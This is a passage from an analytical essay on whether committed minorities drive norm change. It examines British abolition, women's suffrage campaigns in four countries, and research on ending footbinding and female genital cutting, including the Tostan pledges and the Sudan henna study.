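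Seymour Drescher attacked the second claim in *Econocide* (1977), whose title presents abolition as economic suicide. The figures that Kaufmann and Pape take from Drescher and other historians support him. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07, when Parliament abolished the slave trade. British sugar production declined after abolition, whereas the theory puts the decline first. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

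Economic explanations still have some support. Brown accepts that slavery in some older colonies, such as Barbados, had weakened by the 1830s, and that more Britons had come to think free labour superior. Many abolitionists belonged to a middle class rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves. Brown also thinks historians have yet to settle how abolition was related to industrialisation, which happened in Britain at about the same time. Drescher's reply is strong evidence that slavery was not ending in 1807 because it was unprofitable, but it does not rule out that a richer, more urban and more democratic Britain would have turned against slavery without this particular movement.

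Brown argues that ideals alone were not enough to produce a movement against slavery, because abolition also had to seem useful to important people. People had owned slaves throughout recorded history, and ideas that could have justified abolition had existed for centuries. Roman and medieval lawyers had described slavery as contrary to nature. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the enslavement of Native Americans, but his campaign didn't become an attack on slavery everywhere. The quarrel with America made abolition seem useful in the 1770s and 1780s, and Brown doubts that any long-term trend would have done the same.

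MacAskill relies heavily on Brown's work. As Wyman-McCarthy explains, Brown stresses that the moment was contingent, because the circumstances that made people receptive could easily not have arisen. MacAskill instead stresses the choices of activists and rebels at such a moment. He describes it as a time of "plasticity", when values could have settled into several different forms, and he believes that people today are living through another. Both views require favourable circumstances and people prepared to use them, but they have different implications for reformers. If Brown is right, Lay's persistence might have achieved almost nothing in a different century.

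Logos' *What We Owe the Past* criticises MacAskill for reducing Williams to a crude theory of economic inevitability, mentioning the resistance of the enslaved only in passing, and omitting Lay's hostility to the values of the marketplace. It also objects that he cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, even though Blackburn described his own findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. This last objection may be weaker than it looks, because Blackburn could have accepted that slavery helped finance industry without accepting that economic decline ended slavery.

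Plant (2023), reviewing MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, doubts that abolition was contingent for long. Movements for women, gay people and animals seem to have arisen when many people were having similar ideas, so he suspects that without any one activist, change would have come only decades later. He argues that even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, that would not show that anyone can shape the next million years. Three more centuries of slavery would still have been an immense harm to the people who lived through them.

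The movements that Plant compares with abolitionism are less independent than Plant's argument requires. Brown thinks that the campaign for women's rights grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that later movements also made one another more likely. If so, we can't infer from them how often such movements would have arisen without abolitionism.

### Evidence from a single history

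Almost none of the later abolitions is a separate test of whether societies give up slavery by themselves. Brazil and Cuba, for example, acted under British pressure. The ideal test would be a rich industrial country that had little contact with British or American abolitionists and either kept slavery or ended it. Such a country is hard to find, because Britain was pressing other states to end the slave trade for much of the period when they were industrialising.

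France provides some evidence for each side. It abolished slavery during its revolution, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the final abolition to the republican enthusiasm of the 1848 revolution rather than to a British-style mass campaign. This suggests that societies could reach abolition by more than one route. But the restoration of 1802 shows that a government could reverse abolition when it had the power and an interest in doing so.

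Brown thinks the movement was unlikely to arise, but that once it existed, some kind of victory became much more likely, because campaigners could wait for a favourable government. If, for illustration, such an opportunity had a 5 per cent chance of arising each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Nobody could have predicted that Pitt would die in January 1806 or that the next government would last only a year, but a movement prepared to continue for decades did not need that particular opportunity.

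Persistence does not guarantee this result against stronger opponents. American abolitionists exchanged literature and people with the British movement and shared many of its beliefs. But American slaveholders were far wealthier and more powerful than the West Indian planters, and abolition required a constitutional amendment that the slave states could block. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that only war could defeat the slaveholders.

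## Votes for women

An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, a rule that had helped to protect slavery. American women won the vote under the same rule without a war, and women's suffrage went on to succeed almost everywhere. In 1880 virtually no women could vote in national elections, according to *Women & the Vote* by the political scientist Dawn Langan Teele (2020). Every new constitution since 1950 that has given men the vote has given it to women on the same terms.

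British abolition had not changed how power was distributed in Britain. Votes for women would roughly double the electorate, nobody knew how the new voters would vote, and the men who already held power had to agree to the change.

### Four campaigns

In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to give women the vote. The Women's Christian Temperance Union, whose main aim was to restrict alcohol, had campaigned for it with other groups since the mid-1880s. NZHistory, a history website, records petitions with more than 9,000 signatures in 1891 and almost 20,000 in 1892. Both times the more conservative upper house defeated the reform. In 1893 campaigners presented thirteen petitions with 31,872 signatures, which NZHistory puts at almost a quarter of the adult European women in New Zealand.

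The population figures in StatsChat's *Petitions and polls* (2013) make that share plausible. About 107,000 non-Māori women were married or widowed, and another 67,000 were 15 or older and had never married. The signatures amount to 30 per cent of the married and widowed women and 18 per cent of all 174,000, and the number of adult women lay somewhere in between. (At least five pairs of sheets are almost identical, so the true count may be slightly lower.)

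It means little that a quarter is also the share that overturned an established name in the naming experiments, because signing committed these women to nothing further and they had no votes with which to reward or punish anyone. The organisers also had a deadline, since 1893 was an election year and, as the National Library of New Zealand explains, failure would have meant waiting at least three more years. The upper house passed the bill by 20 votes to 18. Two opponents of women's suffrage had changed sides to embarrass the premier, Richard Seddon, who had been working against the bill behind the scenes.

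The American campaign took 72 years. Historians usually date it from a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, whose organisers had learned to campaign in the movement against slavery. Each state decided who could vote, so suffragists had to win the same argument many times. McCammon's *Stirring Up Suffrage Sentiment* describes how they formed organisations in nearly every state. Four western states gave women full voting rights in the 1890s, and no others did until 1910. The main national association had about 13,000 members in 1893, 75,000 in 1910 and, by its own count, two million in 1917. Congress proposed the Nineteenth Amendment in 1919. Tennessee provided the last ratification needed in August 1920, after one young legislator changed his mind.

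The amendment banned discrimination by sex but not by race. Until the 1960s, Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep most black women from voting, as they already did with black men.

In Britain, the "suffragists" of the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, led by Millicent Fawcett, used lawful methods such as lobbying and marches. The "suffragettes" of Emmeline Pankhurst's Women's Social and Political Union broke windows, went on hunger strike in prison and eventually burned buildings. *Militancy shines on the big screen* (Teele, 2015) reports that the suffragists had 53,000 supporters, about ten times as many as the militants, in 480 branches. Several suffrage bills won votes in the House of Commons before 1914, but none could become law without the government's support. A 1918 Act gave the vote to most women over 30, subject to a property qualification, and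 women gained it on the same terms as men in 1928.

In Switzerland, male voters had to approve women's suffrage, because changing the constitution required a majority of both voters and cantons, the regions that make up the country. In 1929 about 170,000 women and 79,000 men signed a petition for women's suffrage, without result. Two-thirds of voters rejected it in a referendum in 1959, and two-thirds accepted it in 1971.

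| Country and year | Recorded supporters | Share of adult women | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1893 | 31,872 women's signatures | Almost 25 per cent of European women | Both houses of Parliament |
| United States, 1910 | 75,000 members | About 0.3 per cent | State legislatures and, usually, male voters |
| United States, 1917 | 2 million members (claimed) | About 7 per cent | The states, and then Congress for the amendment |
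| Britain, before 1914 | 53,000 suffragists, about 5,000 suffragettes | About 0.4 per cent | The government and Parliament |
| Switzerland, 1929 | 170,000 women's signatures | About 12 per cent | Male voters, nationally and by canton |

The shares for the last three countries are rough estimates based on census totals. Signing a petition also takes much less effort than joining an association, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Even so, they don't suggest any particular critical mass. British women won the vote within a few years with a tiny organised movement, while Swiss women waited another 42 years for it after perhaps one in eight of them had signed a petition.

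### Persuasion, elections and allies

Suffragists may have won mainly by organising and changing minds. Teele reports that the countries with the largest movements were among the first to give women the vote, and that early success correlated with public rallies and marches. The rapid growth of the American association just before its victory fits this explanation. McCammon, Campbell and colleagues studied the 29 states where suffragists won significant rights before 1920 and found that suffragists there also benefited from "gendered opportunities", changes in women's position in society that made it easier for men to imagine them as voters.

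It is hard to tell whether the size of a suffrage movement helped win the vote, since people often join a campaign because it already looks likely to win. Nobody has good figures for the size of these movements across countries and over time. Teele also argues that size was partly a result of local conditions. Where inequality was high, for example, educated women who could have led a movement were often more concerned with protecting their class.

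Switzerland provides the best evidence for persuasion, because male voters there had to approve the change. Their support doubled in twelve years, although part of the increase may have come from younger men replacing older ones. In Britain, a majority of MPs supported women's suffrage in principle more than once without giving women the vote.

Teele's *Forging the Franchise* argues that such delays occurred because most politicians resisted giving women the vote until it seemed likely to help them win elections. On this account, reform required close competition between parties and a suffrage movement strong enough to show one party that it would gain from reform. The movement also offered that party an organisation that could bring out the new voters.

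Many of the politicians who gave women the vote had not come to believe in women's equality. Across 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia, governments of the left, centre and right were about equally likely to be in office when women gained the vote. Conservatives in Chile supported the change because they expected devout Catholic women to vote for them. Parties that feared the new voters could insist on giving the vote to only some women. Teele explains the wealth and age requirements in Norway's reform of 1907 and Britain's of 1918 in this way.

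By 1912, British suffragists were frustrated with rallies and leaflets. Teele (2014) explains in *Ordinary Democratization* that the governing Liberals saw a disadvantage in reform, so a group of Liberal suffragists made a pact with the much smaller Labour Party. Labour promised to push for women's suffrage, and in return the suffragists' Election Fighting Fund gave it money and campaign workers to run against Liberals. Labour was too weak to deliver anything at the time, but the promise would become valuable if the party gained power.

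That happened during the First World War, when Labour joined a coalition government. Arthur Henderson, who had helped create the pact, became the first Labour politician to hold government office. The government had to change the electoral law anyway so that returning soldiers could register, and Henderson threatened to resign if the reform left women out.

Teele disputes the common view that women's war work won them the vote. She notes that American women after the Civil War, British women after the Boer War and French women after the First World War all used that argument and failed, while women in several neutral countries won the vote without it. Her comparison is persuasive evidence against war work as a cause, but less persuasive against the war itself. In Britain, the First World War brought Labour into office and forced Parliament to reconsider who could vote. Like the abolitionists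 in 1806, the suffragists were ready for an opportunity they had not created, and without it the pact might have achieved nothing.

In *Bringing Politics Back In*, the opening chapter of her study of the American movement, Corrine McConnaughy (2013) argues that earlier writers studied either politicians' motives ("supply") or pressure from people without the vote ("demand"), but seldom how the two interacted. She adds that they neglected legislatures, where a party leader who would gain from women's votes still has to get a bill past members who may not gain. She therefore emphasises coalitions, arguing that politicians had to take women's suffrage seriously when organised groups of male voters made it one of their own demands, because those groups could punish them and women without votes could not.

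The American West offers some support for this. *How the Vote Was Won* credits the Populists, a party of discontented farmers and workers, with bringing about referendums on women's suffrage in the 1890s. In the early 1900s the Progressives took up suffrage as one of several reforms meant to make politics more democratic. With more parties to choose from, suffragists could threaten to abandon those that ignored them.

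Braun and Kvasnicka (2010), in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, offer a different explanation for why the West gave women the vote first. They found that the most important factor was the scarcity of women there, which meant that men gave up less power by letting women vote than men in the East would have. But the ratio of men to women changes slowly, so it is better at explaining why western states led than why a particular state acted when it did. A shortage of women could have made reform easier for men to accept, while Populists or Progressives prompted states to act.

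Electoral calculation and coalition are hard to separate in practice, and the British pact involved both. *Remember the Ladies*, Teele's chapter on the United States, also combines them with organisation, arguing that a broad coalition of women and competitive state legislatures were both crucial. New Zealand fits this account less well. Its election may have influenced the lower house, but members of the upper house did not face the voters, and two of them decided the outcome out of spite. In Switzerland a party could promise its support but could not deliver the votes of its male supporters, which may help to explain why the country was so late to give women the vote. The suffragists' chances depended heavily on who had the power to decide, so a movement that suited one country's institutions could have failed in another country.

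### Women who opposed the vote

Many women did not want the vote, and some campaigned against it. Teele describes large anti-suffrage organisations run by women in many countries. In Britain the novelist Mary Ward led a women's league against suffrage from 1908, which helped to collect more than 300,000 signatures. Some women thought that politics would damage family life or the charitable work in which they already had influence. Teele emphasises class, because upper-class women were often unwilling to accept the vote for themselves if poor women would get it too.

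In 1895, Massachusetts held a non-binding referendum on whether women should vote in local elections, and allowed women to take part. Fewer than one in twenty eligible women did. Nearly all of them voted yes, while men voted no by about two to one. The low turnout shows that active supporters were few, but it is not proof of hostility, because opponents had encouraged women to stay at home.

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink observe in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) that most women in the world did not at first share the suffragists' view of women's interests, and that the suffragists had to persuade them. Dissidents in Eastern Europe in 1989, by contrast, revealed a majority that already existed but was hidden. Women's suffrage is therefore better evidence than the fall of communism that a committed few can change what people want.

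### Did militancy help?

Teele concludes that the suffragists, not the militant suffragettes, won the vote in Britain. Other historians disagree about how much the militants contributed. Martin Pugh argues in *The March of the Women* that opinion in Parliament had moved towards women's suffrage before militancy began, and that the violence did more harm than good. June Purvis, a biographer of Emmeline Pankhurst, gives the militants much more credit for making the issue impossible to ignore. Holton (1980) studies in *Feminism and Democracy* how the campaigners and the parties reacted to each other, which makes it harder to credit the result to one organisation.

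In May 1911 the House of Commons supported a compromise women's suffrage bill by 255 votes to 88. In March 1912, weeks after suffragettes had smashed windows across central London, it rejected a similar bill by 222 to 208. Some MPs blamed the violence for the defeat. But Irish Nationalist MPs also changed sides, because they feared that a quarrel over suffrage would bring down the government that had promised Ireland self-rule. The votes therefore can't show how much support the window-smashing lost the bill.

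Experiments can isolate how a movement's militant wing, or "radical flank", affects public support for its moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about one group in the animal rights or climate movement. The researchers varied whether this group had moderate or radical aims, and whether it marched peacefully or used tactics such as damaging property. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

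Radical tactics by the first group increased support for the second, more moderate group. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2, and willingness to act on their behalf rose from 48.9 to 53.1. In the animal rights experiment, support for them rose from 5.01 to 5.25. The moderates looked less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with them more. Radical aims did not increase support for the moderates. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was lower when it used radical tactics (2.99) than when it did not (3.94).

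These effects are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary) in each experiment. Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which encourages comparison. Nobody in the experiments tried to convince participants that the two groups were one movement, as opponents of a real campaign would. Participants' support for wider changes, such as climate policies, did not rise or fall.

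Other experiments offer less support for militant tactics. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause itself. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed 485 people invented news about a protest over food at a British university and 455 people invented news about an American campaign against fracking. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but its only effect in the American one was to reduce support for the radicals.

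At most, these results suggest that Britain's suffragettes may have made Fawcett's organisation look reasonable. Both wings wanted the same law but differed in their tactics, and that kind of difference mattered in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. But the main obstacle before 1914 was a government with no interest in acting, and slightly more public sympathy for the moderates would not have removed it. Militancy was also unnecessary elsewhere. New Zealand women won the vote with petitions, and American suffragists used marches and pickets but never adopted the suffragettes' violence.

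### From country to country

Finnemore and Sikkink use women's suffrage as a leading example of how norms spread among governments. They divide the life cycle of a successful norm into three stages. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs such as Fawcett and the American Elizabeth Cady Stanton try to persuade governments to adopt the norm. They need an organisation to work through, and they may deliberately behave "inappropriately" because they want to change the existing idea of proper behaviour. Many norms never get beyond this stage, but if enough governments adopt one, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Other governments then follow because they want to appear legitimate, to fit in with similar countries or to be well thought of, and because earlier adopters and international organisations press them. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and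 stop arguing about it.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a norm rarely tips before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. They call these states a "critical mass", but the figure is a tipping point in the sense used so far. Which states adopt the norm also matters. A ban on land mines, for instance, needs the support of countries that make or use them. About 60 states, roughly a third, supported such a ban by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by that December. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or can predict when one will.

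*The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) analysed when women gained the vote in 133 countries between 1890 and 1990. Finnemore and Sikkink, who draw on it for their evidence on suffrage, put the threshold at 1930, by which time twenty states had given women the vote. They say that no country had done so before then without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, whereas some later did so with no domestic pressure. The first twenty countries adopted women's suffrage over the 82 years following the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier rate.

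The declining importance of domestic politics is good evidence that the process changed, but the evidence for a threshold of one-third is weaker. Finnemore and Sikkink derived the rule partly from this case, so the case can't also confirm it. Teele also counts more than thirty countries with equal voting rights by 1930. If twenty states were a third of the total, there were about sixty, and thirty would be half. The counts probably differ because of what each includes as a state, since Teele includes countries that became part of the Soviet Union.

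Imitation also does not fully explain the later acceleration. When twenty of the sixty states had adopted women's suffrage, only about forty remained, so at least eight of the next 48 adopters must have joined the list of states later. Powerful states spread the norm partly by imposing it, as they did with the abolition of slavery. Teele calculates that a conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform in 28 per cent of the countries where women have gained the vote.

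Switzerland held out for four decades after the supposed tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments that are insecure about their international standing to adopt new norms most eagerly, and the Swiss government had little reason to feel insecure. But foreign opinion mattered in the end. In 1968 the government proposed to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for its ban on women voting, and the protests that followed helped bring about the second referendum.

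Some researchers think that a norm's content affects its chances of spreading. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a hypothesis by Sikkink and Margaret Keck that norms promising legal equality, or protecting vulnerable people from bodily harm, spread especially well between cultures. If so, good values would have an advantage that the simulations of committed minorities leave out. But the best-known examples are campaigns that succeeded, and norms of racial superiority and imperial rule were once powerful too. Richard Price rejects this kind of explanation for the ban on chemical weapons, which he studied, because he considers other weapons just as terrible and governments have not banned them in the same way.

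Women's suffrage has lasted well so far, partly because women can vote out politicians who try to take it away. That protection is weaker for smaller groups. Some women voted in New Jersey and in what is now Québec before lawmakers there restricted the vote to men. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, but white-controlled state governments had taken it from most of them by the early twentieth century. Women make up about half the electorate, so it would be much harder for a government to exclude them through ordinary elections.

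## Footbinding and female genital cutting

Governments have often failed to end customs that families carry out at home. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish footbinding in 1665 and again in 1847. The custom had lasted about a thousand years when families in much of the country began to give it up around 1900, and it largely disappeared within a generation. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, credits groups of parents who pledged to stop together, and predicts that similar pledges would help to end female genital cutting in Africa. Development agencies have since spent millions of dollars a year on programmes based on this idea. If this idea is right, a small group can end a nearly universal custom, provided that the custom is a convention.

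### Pledges and the marriage market

Women usually began binding a girl's feet when she was between six and eight. They folded the four smaller toes under, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night. The pain lasted for years, and by one estimate a tenth of girls died. In 1835, between 50 and 80 per cent of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the area.

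Mackie argues that families bound their daughters' feet so that the girls could marry. People took bound feet as a sign that a girl would be a faithful wife, so even parents who hated the custom risked leaving a daughter without a husband if they didn't bind her feet. No family could safely stop alone, although nearly all would have been better off if they had stopped together.

Parents who took the pledge promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered because it gave the daughters somebody to marry.

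Mackie uses a diagram without numbers to show how large such a group must be, and the numbers here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose about a hundred families marry among themselves, and n is the number of other families that leave their daughters' feet natural. Binding is worth 0.2n to a family, and natural feet are worth 0.8n − 20. Binding gains value as n rises because it makes a daughter stand out more. When everyone binds, binding is worth 0, and a family that stops alone gets −20. When 25 others have stopped, natural feet are also worth 0. Any larger group therefore gains by stopping together, even though its children have fewer families to marry into.

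The tipping point is higher, at 34 families, because a family deciding by itself does better with natural feet only when 0.8n − 20 exceeds 0.2n. Mackie's diagram shows that a member could still gain by breaking the pledge before that point, although he writes that the temptation disappears once the group is large enough to benefit. Something therefore has to hold the group together until it reaches the tipping point. Pledges were public and breaking one damaged a family's honour, so in effect they made ordinary parents behave like a committed minority.

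The group can also lower the tipping point by changing what others think of the custom. If a campaign convinces everyone that binding is worth 5 less than they had thought and natural feet 5 more, the two choices become equally good once about 17 families have stopped binding. Since 25 have already stopped, the remaining families stop too.

Missionaries founded the first society of this kind in 1874 for their Chinese converts, borrowing the idea from the pledges that American campaigners against alcohol used. Western women started a national Natural Foot Society in 1895, and Chinese reformers founded their own in 1897. The reformers' society eventually had 300,000 members, less than 0.1 per cent of China's population of about 450 million. But families married locally, and Mackie argues that once one local marriage market had tipped, it could help to tip others that overlapped with it.

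The best-known figures come from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing, where the share with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These are presumably shares of girls reaching the age for binding, since many women with bound feet would still have been alive in 1919. The speed of the decline fits a convention that has passed its tipping point. Mackie also argues that the decline came too early for modernisation in general to explain it, because parents in Chinese cities still arranged most marriages for decades afterwards.

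### Girls who sat and spun

Sudden change can have other causes. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, the anthropologists Bossen and Gates argue that footbinding kept young girls at home doing work their families needed. They interviewed about 1,800 elderly women in villages across China. They found that binding lasted longest where making cloth at home still paid, and began to decline only when cheaper factory goods arrived (CNN 2017). Girls learned to spin at six or seven, roughly when their mothers bound their feet.

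An eighty-year-old woman told Bossen and Gates that her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, made her walk home and then sat her down to spin. She later spun for other people in exchange for money and steamed bread. But her mother had also told her that nobody would want a girl with such big feet. Her story fits both explanations, and a mother could easily have had both reasons.

Mackie saw some of Gates's early results just before publishing in 1996. Her interviewees almost never recalled a campaign against footbinding, which suggested to her that the societies contributed little to ending it in the countryside. Mackie replied that the societies could have influenced villages indirectly, and that his theory allowed for families weighing a daughter's labour against her marriage. He also noted that Gates agreed with him that binding ended quickly wherever it ended.

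Later evidence gives less support to the marriage explanation. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) used interviews with more than 7,000 women from 12 inland provinces, 57 per cent of whom had had bound feet at some time. Girls who did handicraft work, especially for sale or wages, were more likely to have bound feet, but those who had heard of a government ban were no less likely to have them than those who had not. Earlier research using these interviews found that, for most women, binding made no significant difference to whether they married or whether they married into a richer family.

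A false belief can sustain a convention, so this last result alone doesn't refute Mackie. But according to Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, women still believed that bound feet led to better marriages even as the custom ended. This is a greater problem for Mackie, whose account implies that the belief should have changed first.

The economic evidence has weaknesses too. A girl who could hardly walk was an obvious choice for spinning, so binding may have led to handwork as well as handwork to binding. The interviews also come from rural, inland places. Binding ended decades earlier on the coast and in the cities, where the societies began and where their pledges probably mattered most. In Taiwan, the share of women with bound feet fell from 68 to 11 per cent between 1905 and 1920, according to *What led to the demise of foot binding*. Cheng, Fan and Wu (2021), in *Sweet Unbinding*, link the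 change there to the rapid growth of sugarcane farming. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, find that earlier in the custom's history, competition for husbands encouraged binding, and that it was less common where losing a woman's labour meant a greater economic loss.

The anti-footbinding societies may well have tipped some urban marriage markets, but much of rural China seems to have given up footbinding when cheap factory cloth made girls' handwork less valuable. Footbinding is therefore weaker evidence that a pledged minority can change a norm than it appears from the Tinghsien figures.

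### Public declarations in Senegal

Female genital cutting covers several procedures that injure or remove part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In infibulation, the most severe form, the cutter removes tissue and closes the wound, leaving only a small opening. Cutting has no known health benefits and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and death in childbirth.

In 2024 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated that more than 230 million living girls and women had undergone cutting, 15 per cent more than its estimate eight years earlier. The World Health Organization gave the same figure in 2025. The total can rise even when a girl's risk of being cut falls, because populations are growing quickly in many of the countries where cutting is common.

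Mackie heard about infibulation as a graduate student and was reminded of footbinding, according to UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10*. Mothers organise both customs out of concern for their daughters' futures. His best evidence that cutting was also a trap came from a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. Sixty per cent of the women wanted to abolish the practice, but 66 per cent planned to have their own daughters cut, so at least a quarter must have planned to follow a custom they wanted abolished.

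In 1997, women in the Senegalese village of Malicounda publicly declared that they would stop cutting. They had taken classes with Tostan, an organisation that teaches villagers about health and human rights. Neither the women nor Tostan knew of Mackie's theory. Nearby villages began to make their own pledges. Mackie wrote that the Malicounda pledge had "succeeded unequivocally", but he was judging a test of his own prediction.

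Tostan and other organisations turned this into a standard method. Staff spend a long time in a community gradually persuading families to stop, then hold a large public celebration once they think enough have agreed. The celebration is meant to show families who still cut their daughters how many others have stopped, so that they conclude uncut girls will now find husbands.

Nafissatou Diop and Ian Askew (2009) compared 20 villages in Tostan's programme with 20 similar villages outside it. Women in the programme's villages reported less cutting of daughters aged ten and under than before, whether or not they had attended the classes. There was no such fall in the comparison villages. This suggests that the change spread beyond the people Tostan had taught. But the villages were not assigned at random, and the results rely on what parents said. Parents had reason to hide cutting because Senegal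 had made it a crime in 1999, and those who had just heard a public promise to stop had a further reason. The decline also doesn't show that the villages had passed a tipping point.

### Forty-five communities in Sudan

If cutting is a convention, it should leave a recognisable pattern. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, looked for it in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They began with a simple model in which families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a marriage happens only if both families cut or neither does. A marriage is worth b, and cutting costs a family c. If a share p of families cut, a family that cuts can expect pb − c and a family that doesn't can expect (1 − p)b. The two are equal when

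p = (b + c)/(2b)

If families value a marriage at 10 and the harm of cutting at 2, the tipping point is 60 per cent. When more than 60 per cent of families cut, the others do better by joining them, until everyone cuts. When fewer do, cutting disappears. A mixed community can't last, so nearly every community should have a cutting rate close to zero or 100 per cent.

The researchers needed a way to measure cutting without relying on parents' answers. In Gezira, families put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at no other time in early childhood, and traces stay on the toenails for several weeks. Most girls who are cut have it done by the summer before they start school at six. In June and July 2013, photographers and doctors visited one school in each of 45 communities. The photographers took pictures of the feet of nearly all the girls starting school, and the doctors asked each girl,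 during a routine medical examination, whether she had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

The data covered 2,265 girls in 45 communities. One community had a cutting rate of 100 per cent, and the rest were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from communities that didn't. Efferson and colleagues compared three statistical models. In the first, all communities had the same underlying rate; in the second, each community had either a high rate or a low one; and in the third, every community had its own rate. The third fitted far better than the others, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Families that cut and families that didn't were often neighbours.

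One objection is that neighbours may belong to different marriage markets, one that requires cutting and one that rejects it. The researchers extended their model to allow for this and found that a mixed community was still unstable. They also gave 2,260 adults a test of unconscious attitudes, which measured whether people more readily associated good words with drawings of cut girls or uncut girls. Two separate norms should have produced two clusters of scores, one on each side of zero, but the scores formed a single cluster with an average close to zero.

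A survey taken in one summer can't rule out that the communities were changing from one norm to the other, but 44 of them would have had to be partway through the change at the same time. The results also don't show that families ignore one another, because in every community some people said that their family would refuse a marriage over the other family's cutting practices. But the study is strong evidence against the idea that whole communities are trapped in a custom that no one can abandon on their own.

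Efferson's blog post *The promise and the peril of using social influence* describes similar evidence from the same year. Marc Bellemare, Lindsey Novak and Tara Steinmetz used different data from 13 West African countries and also found large differences at a very local level. Some families may cut because they think their religion requires it or that it makes a girl feminine, and they would have reason to continue even if every neighbour stopped.

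Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar that the Sudanese study had not tested any programme. It therefore can't show that public declarations fail, but it does suggest how they could mislead. Sonja Vogt, who led the study with him, warned in a University of Zurich announcement that a declaration might simply bring together families already inclined to stop and have little effect on the rest.

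### Whom to persuade

Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in a paper with the same title as the blog post, examined what happens when everyone wants to conform to some extent but people differ in their attachment to the custom. Each family has a threshold, as in Granovetter's crowd. A programme creates a committed minority by persuading some families to stop whatever others do, and the paper examines how many other families then follow.

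Which families a programme persuades can determine whether a whole community stops cutting, as an invented example shows. In a community of 100 families, 20 will stop once 15 families have stopped, 30 will stop once 35 have, another 30 once 60 have, and the last 20 once 75 have. A programme can persuade 20 families. If it persuades the 20 most willing, no others follow, because the next group is waiting for 35. If it persuades a representative 20, only four of them come from the most willing group. The other 16 in that group see that 20 families have stopped, and join them. That makes 36, which is enough for the next group, and eventually all 100 stop, as they also would if the programme persuaded the 20 most reluctant families.

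A programme that persuades willing families is persuading people who would have followed others anyway, which leaves fewer people to follow. Yet Efferson and colleagues note that programmes against cutting have traditionally worked with the people and communities most favourable to ending it.

A field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities confirmed that reluctant families are also harder to persuade. Suppose that the representative 20 include ten families from the two most reluctant groups, and that all ten refuse. Only ten families then stop, too few to persuade even the most willing of the others to stop. In the researchers' simulations, with this kind of resistance, the choice of target often had very little effect on how far change spread.

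People's attitudes before the programme began mattered more than the programme's size or target. Change spread widely whatever the programme did if most families were already fairly willing to stop, but hardly spread at all if most were strongly attached to cutting. In the naming game, by contrast, the size of the committed minority could decide the outcome because nobody cared which name won. If the model is right, minorities of the same size and determination could succeed in one community and fail in another.

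The model also includes people's tendency to associate with others who share their views. Weak clustering can help a small programme, because the new behaviour needs to take hold in only one part of the community. Stronger clustering usually keeps the change from spreading to everyone else. Choosing families at random then works best, because it puts a few of them in each cluster. The link between a custom and a group's identity, which blocked change in the American election experiment, is usually a bigger obstacle for reformers than clustering. When a council of local men in the Meru district of Kenya banned cutting in 1956, many people saw its members as servants of the colonial government. Thousands defied the ban, and some girls cut one another with razor blades.

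Because of these difficulties, researchers have looked for ways to change what families want as well as what they expect of their neighbours. Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), surveying research on norms in developing countries, separates three influences on behaviour: the value people place on an action for its own sake, its material costs and benefits, and the reactions of others. A pledge mainly addresses the reactions of others. Efferson and Vogt's team instead made films in which people from the same culture disagreed about cutting, so that opposition did not appear to come from outsiders. Efferson describes these films as an effective way to use the differences that already exist within a community.

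Communities may also be able to abandon a practice in stages. La Ferrara (2025) models a mild version of a practice as a stepping stone between the harmful version and abandonment, and applies the idea to changes in the type of cutting in Somalia. Suppose that abandoning infibulation completely would bring a family a benefit of 10 but a loss of 12 from social disapproval. No family would do it alone. If switching to a milder form brings a benefit of 4 and a loss of 3, families will switch, and they will later stop altogether if the remaining benefit of 6 comes with a loss of 5. No committed minority is necessary. But if the last step brings a loss of 7, families will stay with the milder form, and their daughters will still undergo cutting.

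## Mass protest and the 3.5 per cent rule

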